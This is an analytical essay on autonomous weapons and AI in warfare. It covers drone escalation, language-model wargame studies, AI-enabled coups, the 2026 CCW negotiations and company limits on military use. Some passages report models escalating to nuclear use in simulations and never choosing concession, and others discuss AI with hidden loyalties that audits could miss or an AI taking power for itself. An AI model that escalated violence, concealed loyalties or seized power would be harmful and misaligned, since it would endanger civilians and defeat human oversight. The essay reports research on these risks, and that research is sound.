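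This is good evidence of how American officers react, but Chinese or Russian officers may react differently, as Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world* (2019) points out. Restraint can also encourage attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft, presumably because they expected little retaliation. An unmanned force may also be a less convincing warning. Military Times reports that players choosing between a B-2 bomber and an unmanned equivalent sometimes picked the bomber because it showed "skin in the game".

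Drones probably make small uses of force more common, but they probably also make the loss of an aircraft less dangerous, because no crew dies. But if an autonomous drone kills a border patrol, the other side has deaths to avenge and may not believe that the software made a mistake. Nobody has measured how drones change the number of incidents or the chance that one leads to war. If they doubled the number, that chance would have to fall by more than half for wars to become rarer.

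### Faster than people can step in

On 6 May 2010, an American fund's trading program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, with no limit on price or time. High-speed programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. The Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The recovery began after the Chicago exchange's software paused futures trading for five seconds.

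Scharre and others have warned of a military equivalent, a "flash war". For example, patrol drones from two countries could meet at a border and one could fire by mistake. The other side's software would return fire, both networks would send reinforcements, and the countries would be fighting before any general had decided to.

Whether a fight between autonomous weapons escalates depends on how strongly their software responds to attacks. If each side answers every attack with one that is 20% larger, the attacks grow to about six times their original size after ten exchanges (1.2^10). If each side answers with one that is 20% smaller, they shrink to about a tenth (0.8^10) and the fight dies out. Speed doesn't change these results, but it determines how long people have to correct a bad rule. Ten exchanges take less than two minutes at ten seconds each, but two and a half days at six hours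 each.

Even a few minutes for a person to assess a warning can be valuable. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide quickly whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Software that responded to warnings automatically would have needed someone to think of that reasoning beforehand.

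A flash war would be harder to stop or undo than a stock market crash, because an exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel some trades afterwards, while nobody can halt two armies at once or reverse the deaths. But drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of bombs and charge, which would limit how fast and how far the fighting could spread. At 100 kilometres an hour, reinforcements 50 kilometres away need half an hour to arrive. A flash war is therefore most plausible where armed machines already face each other at close range, or in cyberspace. Armies could build in pauses, for instance by letting drones defend themselves but requiring a person to order any attack beyond the border, though each side would have to accept the risk that its enemy doesn't pause.

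### Language models in simulated crises

The software's recommendations also affect how a crisis develops. Several groups have tested language models as leaders or advisers in simulations. These simulations run in turns, so they test how the models respond to a crisis, not what happens at machine speed.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Eight imaginary nations, all run by the same language model, interacted for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times, and didn't tell the models it was a simulation. All five models escalated to some extent, often suddenly, and tended to build up their armed forces.

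GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions used them in about 7%, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 still suggests that training makes a great difference.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis near Taiwan in which an American AI weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. They then had three language models simulate teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. The researchers counted a match when they found no statistically significant difference, which is weak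 evidence of agreement with so few human teams.

In the first half of the game, the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Describing all the players on a team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the simulated team did. A general who used such a model to predict how a particular enemy would react could be badly misled.

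In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones for use against forces in the field. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or surrender, and no model chose any of them.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is a reason for some caution about orders like "take the village by dawn", since a deadline for achieving a result may encourage escalation. An expiry time on permission to attack is different because it only ends the permission.

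The rules of Payne's game partly explain the results. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate and almost none to concede. The game also included accidents that made a chosen action more severe. These accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes Payne for sometimes writing as if GPT-5.2 had been willing to choose it too.

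*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, describes a game that went very differently. The AI players, two nuclear states with a border dispute, avoided war even after one of them received extra nuclear weapons. But when the researchers then gave that state the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson can't say for certain why their results differed from Payne's, because they ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. Their result still matters here because the objective they added is a general order without any limits.

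*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more of the blame on the text the models were trained on. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, with much less about backing down or living with defeat. This could well be part of the explanation, but the same models resolved League and Dawson's crisis peacefully until their instructions changed.

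*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test that removed the incentive to win. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%.

The figure of less than 2% is a share of answers and the 95% is a share of games, which explains part of the gap between them. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include it. The rest of the gap must come from other factors, such as the rewards, the deadlines, the opponent's moves and the choice of models.

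Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, the five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The language of the question can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

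Simulated play can prove that a particular model, with particular instructions, sometimes escalates. If researchers run enough games and change one thing at a time, it can also show which changes to the instructions matter. It can't show how often a model would escalate in a real crisis, where the stakes and the information are different and people may overrule it. As League and Dawson point out, running one model a thousand times measures its bias precisely but doesn't correct it. Companies have also replaced all the models in these experiments, so an army would have to test the model it meant to use.

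### Killing at scale without operators

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which he appears, shows swarms of palm-sized explosive drones hunting down students and politicians.

He argues that autonomous weapons would let a few people kill on a large scale. An attacker with rifles needs roughly a thousand times as many gunmen to kill a thousand times as many people, and piloted drones need pilots. But one person can launch ten thousand weapons that find their own victims as easily as ten, so the number of deaths depends on money rather than recruits. Nuclear weapons also let a few people kill a great many, but they are very hard to make and destroy everything nearby. Small drones could leave a city standing and kill only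 people of a certain age or sex, or people whose faces are on a list.

Poor recognition of combatants would not stop someone from using autonomous weapons to massacre a crowd, because that only requires software that finds human beings. The attacker may not care if the software misses a third of them or kills the wrong ones.

In a reply to the film, Scharre argued that governments had no reason to supply terrorists with such weapons and that defences against small drones were already appearing. Money is less of an obstacle than labour. If a suitable drone costs $500, ten thousand cost $5 million, which a rich cult or a drug cartel could afford. If each drone takes ten minutes to assemble, arm and check, ten thousand take about 1,670 hours, or nearly a year for one person working full time. The attackers would also need tonnes of explosives, somewhere to store them, and a way to launch the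 swarm without an accident or an informer giving them away.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 showed that an attacker can hide drones deep inside a country and surprise a major military power, but also that such an attack can require long preparation by a state. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and damaged or destroyed bombers thousands of kilometres from the front. The service took about a year and a half to prepare, and by Ukraine's account each drone had its own pilot. Autonomy would have removed the need for the pilots but not for most of the other work.

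Terrorists have had trouble with promising weapons before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own nerve gas factory, yet its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. Drones are easier to buy and use than nerve gas, but nets and interceptors can stop many of them around a parliament or an airfield. Few cities could protect every school and market this way.

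Russell is probably right that autonomy makes it easier for a few people to kill dozens or hundreds. For killing tens of thousands, his argument applies better to governments and large armed groups, which can already handle the logistics but have always needed people willing to kill. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part in the killing in Rwanda in 1994, and a government with enough autonomous drones would need far fewer.

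### When there are no soldiers to refuse

The same dependence on willing people limits what a government can do to its own citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit, and their case has four main steps:

1. Even dictators need soldiers to use force for them and officials to run the state.
2. Soldiers and officials can refuse, and a seizure of power fails if enough of them do.
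3. AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace many of these people.
4. If that AI obeys one person or a small group, they can seize power without anybody else's consent.

Past cases partly support the second step. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him, other officers obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. One refusal is therefore rarely enough unless others join in or the leaders fear that they will.

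A coup plotter who relies on human troops has to worry about how thousands of people will react. Machines that take orders from one command system would all obey or all refuse. A general order adds to the danger, because nobody reading "keep the square clear tonight" would know in advance that the machines may shoot at students. Human soldiers given the same order would find that out when the students arrived, and could still put down their rifles.

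Forethought's summary *AI-enabled coups* lists three dangers. AI systems might be loyal only to an institution's leaders, they might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people might gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Tom Davidson, who works at the research group, describes several routes to power in Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025). Plotters could take over an existing army, a private group could build its own armed machines, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their own power.

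Human soldiers carry out coups as well as prevent them. Chile's armed forces overthrew an elected president in 1973, which the generals could not have done with an army of machines that obeyed only the elected government. But such an army would also leave a country exposed to a president who abused his power.

The third step is a forecast. The drones of 2026 need people to charge, arm and repair them, and those people can refuse too. Still, a few hundred technicians might be easier to select for loyalty, or to frighten, than an army of conscripts. A coup plotter also needs only enough machines to hold the capital for a few days until everyone else gives in, not machines that can run a country. The danger could therefore arrive well before AI can replace most soldiers.

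### Building refusal back in

One remedy is to program the machines to refuse clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to fire on unarmed protesters or arrest the members of parliament. This would work best against crude orders. In a coup, both sides usually claim to be the lawful government, and software can hardly settle a constitutional dispute that judges disagree about. A plotter may also describe the protesters as armed insurgents, and the machine might have no other source of information. Whoever controls the software updates could remove the restriction. Armies also object that an enemy might learn to trigger the refusal during an invasion.

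Dividing command among several people is more promising. American nuclear missile crews already need two officers to turn their keys together. Suppose five officials held keys to a country's armed machines and any three could authorise using them at home. If each had an independent 10% chance of joining a coup, the chance that at least three would join would be about 0.9%. But if each had an independent 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that too few were available would be about 6%. A president who appointed all five would choose loyal people, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. The keys offer real protection only if courts, opposition parties or regional governments choose some of the holders.

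Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers would make it harder for one company to hide a loyalty in every drone a country owns, but it wouldn't help against a president who lawfully commands all the drones. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that audits could miss a well-hidden loyalty, because it might affect a drone's behavior only on the day of the coup.

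A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* describes a further danger for the plotters. They would have to trust their AI to seize power, and few people would be left who could control it, so an AI with its own aims could take power for itself. This might deter a sensible plotter, but people who attempt coups already take enormous risks.

The simplest safeguard is to keep enough human soldiers and police that no government could hold a capital without them. This doesn't depend on software working as intended. But it gives up some of the savings that make armies want drones, and a country losing a war for lack of soldiers will find it very hard to keep thousands of them at home.

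## What states and companies have agreed to forbid

No treaty specifically bans fully autonomous weapons. The laws of war limit how armies may use them, as with any weapon, and governments have argued since 2013 about whether to add new rules. The plan with the widest support, which diplomats call the *two-tier approach*, would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

### Which weapons each tier would cover

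The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes banning autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people directly. All others would be legal, but with limits on their targets, where and for how long they operate, and the scale of their use. In August 2026 the ICRC offered states draft wording that would ban any weapon set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon whose target profile represents people. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

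This wording would ban the quadcopters reportedly tested near Bakhmut, even though the area held only soldiers, because their software looked for people as well as vehicles. A drone that hunts tanks would fall in the regulated tier even though its attacks kill the crew, because its target profile describes a vehicle. The drone would not be allowed to target the same crew beside the tank. The reason for this distinction, which can look arbitrary, is that a person's status can change in seconds, while a tank's rarely does.

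The order to keep a road closed overnight would break several of the proposed rules. The drones would not be allowed to attack a van, which isn't military by nature, or anyone on foot. If the captain can't foresee what the planning software will treat as a threat, the ban on unpredictable weapons might also apply. The rules would still allow an order like "stop any tanks that use this road tonight", which is much less general.

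An earlier draft of the UN text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), dealt with such orders more directly. It would have limited the number of attacks a system can make by itself and barred the system from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without a person. Lawyers could dispute what "significantly" means.

### Thirteen years of talks

The members of the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the contents of a possible agreement while leaving open whether it would be a treaty.

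Support for a treaty grew during the drafting. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria had meanwhile warned against agreeing just to reach an agreement. Its delegate said that a poor definition adopted that way could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's report of the session.

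The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition might block it. Besides characterizing these weapons, the report lists measures for obeying existing law. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of operations. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or neutralise a weapon. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and they may not transfer responsibility to a machine.

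These measures are sensible, but hardly any of them forbids something that was previously legal. The text does not ban targeting people. Earlier drafts restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, but the final text does not. Before the November conference, the ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles. It said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

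Even the word "must" has less force than it seems to. In a statement for the record on 4 September, preserved in a United Nations transcript, Turkey, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, said it took every "must" to reflect duties that a state already has. It added that its acceptance should not count as evidence that the rules bind everybody through customary law, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty.

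### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Members considered three main proposals for the experts' next task. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a detailed account from a Japanese news site, presents them alongside the outcome.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
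|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed the third proposal early in the week. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, which in practice gives each member a veto. Russia used its veto on the first day to block the agenda, and the conference never adopted one.

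Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was then weakened. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, meaning that somebody disputed them. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions allowing any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

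States have given the experts until 2028 to draft, by consensus, an instrument setting out how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states can implement that law. The experts will also consider whether the law needs developing and recommend whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. They next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

The final document doesn't name the states that objected, and the decisive sessions were closed. The evidence about who blocked the treaty mandate therefore comes from reporters, campaigners and the states' own papers, but it is consistent. The legal news site Jurist names the United States among the opponents, as does a Swissinfo report excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). In its working paper of 4 November, the United States argued openly for a non-binding document.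 Russia seems to have objected to more of the wording.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new task goes further than the old one because the experts must now write an instrument, not just its elements. But any state can block the report in 2028, just as any state could have blocked a mandate to negotiate this year.

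### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so the balance of opinion is easier to see there. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
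| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Each resolution went further than the last. States used the first mainly to request a report on governments' views, and the one of 29 October 2026 to call on the CCW's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. Keeping 163 votes for the stronger text is therefore more impressive than it looks from the flat totals. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and has voted against since President Trump returned to office. None of the resolutions is binding, and a government gives up very little by voting for one.

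### The case against new law

The American argument has four main steps:

1. The law of war already applies to every attack, whatever the weapon.
2. Autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.
3. Nobody has shown that these weapons need further legal restrictions, which could rule out some useful ones.
4. A non-binding document is easier to revise as technology changes, and states can follow it at once without ratifying anything.

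The first step is correct. The second is plausible, but nobody has published the comparison between soldiers and machines that would support it. The American timetable is awkward for the fourth, because its first version would have arrived a year after the majority's draft protocol. However, a protocol takes time to come into force after states adopt it. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, took almost three years, so a text finished in 2028 might bind nobody until about 2031.

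Before its votes changed, the United States also had a more basic objection. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. The September characterization resolves at least the first disagreement, about which weapons are under discussion.

Russia likewise holds that existing law covers autonomous weapons. It adds that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, citing its own 2024 working paper. Russia reportedly uses such weapons in the war it is fighting, which gives it an obvious motive for taking this position, though the position could still be right.

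Israel argues that autonomy can make attacks more precise. It has only seconds to react to some rocket and drone attacks, so it worries about wording that could cover its air defences. India called a binding treaty premature when it voted against the 2023 resolution, and said that a parallel process in the Assembly would undermine the CCW, where all the major military powers take part. India has also warned against stigmatising a technology that developing countries may need.

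China's position is the hardest to classify. It said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a paper it submitted in 2022 has its own two tiers, "unacceptable" and "acceptable". But a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five of these features: it is lethal, no person intervenes at any point, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. The ban probably wouldn't cover the Bakhmut quadcopters, because they didn't keep learning, and it certainly wouldn't cover a swarm with an off switch. China abstained on this year's resolution.

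### The case for it

Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules were written for people, not machines, to follow when deciding on attacks. The ICRC accepts that the law already restricts autonomous weapons but says it leaves questions open. For example, states disagree about how certain an attacker must be of a target, and the law doesn't specify how large an area a commander can responsibly leave to a machine, or for how long. Clear rules might also help manufacturers avoid having to redesign products that turn out to be illegal.

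The ICRC's second argument is that the protocol on blinding lasers, which 111 states had joined by May 2026, banned them before armies used them widely. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser does and lost little by giving it up, whereas drones that keep working when jammed are useful to both sides in Ukraine today. Anti-personnel mines may be a better precedent, because armies already had huge numbers of them when most states banned them in 1997.

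A strong practical objection is that a treaty without the great powers would bind only the states that join. 日本時事新聞 makes this point about Japan, whose neighbours Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution while China abstained. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, but it still nearly ended the open trade in these mines, and for years the United States mostly kept to its terms outside Korea. In 2025, however, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start.

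Supporters could negotiate such a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, or through the General Assembly. Løvold thinks they now have to. No country could then veto the treaty, and supporters could probably get a ban on weapons that target people. But the treaty would have no chance of binding the countries that build most of these weapons, at least at first. The choice was less stark while consensus still looked possible in Geneva, and the mandate until 2028 gives hesitant governments a reason to delay the decision.

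### How anyone would check

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a pilot's approval before it fires. A software update can remove that requirement without any change to the aircraft, its camera or its computer.

A ban on targeting people would be especially hard to check, because a drone must be able to recognise people even to hold fire when somebody is standing near a tank. To make it target people instead, a programmer might need to change only what it does after recognising someone. Ukrainian specialists found categories in the code of the Russian Molniya drone, but an inspector who found a "person" category in a drone's code would still have to work out what it was for. States are also reluctant to allow such inspections. In September, Turkey said on the record that the UN text should not require countries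 to share source code or training data.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed in 2013 to check the attacks instead of the weapons. An army would keep the video, sensor data and orders for each attack. A computer would calculate a short code from that record, and the army would immediately deposit the code with an international body. Nobody could learn anything about the attack from the code, but an altered record would no longer match it. After an alleged violation, the army would have to hand over the original record.

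Random checks could make this fairly effective. If 2% of an army's attacks broke the rules, inspectors who examined 100 records at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.98^100). But the method works only for attacks that leave a record. A drone that explodes destroys its own memory, and one flying without a radio link can't send a copy first. An army could also choose not to register its illegal attacks.

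So verification would be poor, but a treaty could still be useful. Most of the law of war has no inspectors, including the rule against attacking civilians and the protocol on blinding lasers. A treaty that protected states from surprise attack would need much better checks, since one cheat could be disastrous. But a treaty meant mainly to protect civilians can do some good if most members obey it and journalists or prosecutors catch some of the others.

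### What the American directive requires

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Under it, a weapon that passes a review procedure may select and attack targets, including people, without anyone approving each attack. News reports sometimes wrongly describe the directive as a ban on such weapons.

Under the January 2023 text, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, first before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers at the second stage are the Pentagon's top officials for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they have to establish that:

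- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force
- the weapon will complete its attacks within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator
- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts
- the design reduces the likelihood and the consequences of failures, including tampering
- operators have suitable training, and lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

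If the software later changes, for example through machine learning, testers must check again that it is still safe. The directive exempts several groups of weapons, such as semi-autonomous ones and supervised guns that defend ships or bases with people in them. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

Nothing in the list rules out an order to keep a road closed. But it would be hard to show that the tests were realistic, since testers would have to try everything the software might take for a threat. Strict reviewers would probably refuse to approve the weapon, though reviewers in a hurry could decide that a few hundred simulated nights were enough. The Pentagon doesn't routinely publish their decisions, so outsiders can't tell how strict its reviewers are.

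The directive is also not a law. The department can rewrite it, although it must notify Congress of changes. President Trump ordered an update in June, and the deadline for it passed on 3 September. As of December 2026, the 2023 requirements are therefore a poor guide to what the Pentagon will require of a weapon it fields in 2028. A Senate committee has endorsed a draft law that would give the phrase about human judgement a firmer legal basis.

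### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also set limits by refusing to sell. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was already running on classified networks. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic was willing to accept that term except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

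Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second exception on 26 February. He said that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He also said that the necessary oversight did not exist yet. He did not argue that such weapons are wrong in themselves, and said they might one day prove critical to national defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

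Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans to use Claude in either way, that the law and their own policies already set the limits, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. The last point is a serious one, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that the software won't be withdrawn during a war. But a company may normally decide what it sells, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier.

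On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which rested on a different law. Together, the two provisional rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work for other agencies. Neither decided whether a supplier may forbid the military to use its model in a weapon.

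### What the other companies promised

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published wording bars using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The ban applies only where such a requirement exists, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to control each attack. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to them would not loosen it. It also said its models would run only in data centres, not aboard weapons. That excludes a drone that carries the model and works without a link, but a model in a data centre could still plan what linked drones do.

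Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after staff protested against its work on Project Maven. It dropped the promise in February 2025, but a year later it withdrew from the Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge for drone software. Bloomberg reported that Google cited a lack of resources but had withdrawn after an internal ethics review.

Anthropic had also tried to enter the contest. According to Bloomberg, it proposed using Claude to turn a commander's intent into instructions and to coordinate the drones. Under the proposal, people could monitor and stop the drones, and Claude would have no role in choosing targets. The Pentagon did not select the bid. The bid was consistent with Anthropic's refusal, since a model can translate "form a line" without helping to choose a target. But translating an order to keep a road closed may involve deciding whether a van counts as a threat,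 and none of these companies has specified in its published limits who must make that decision.
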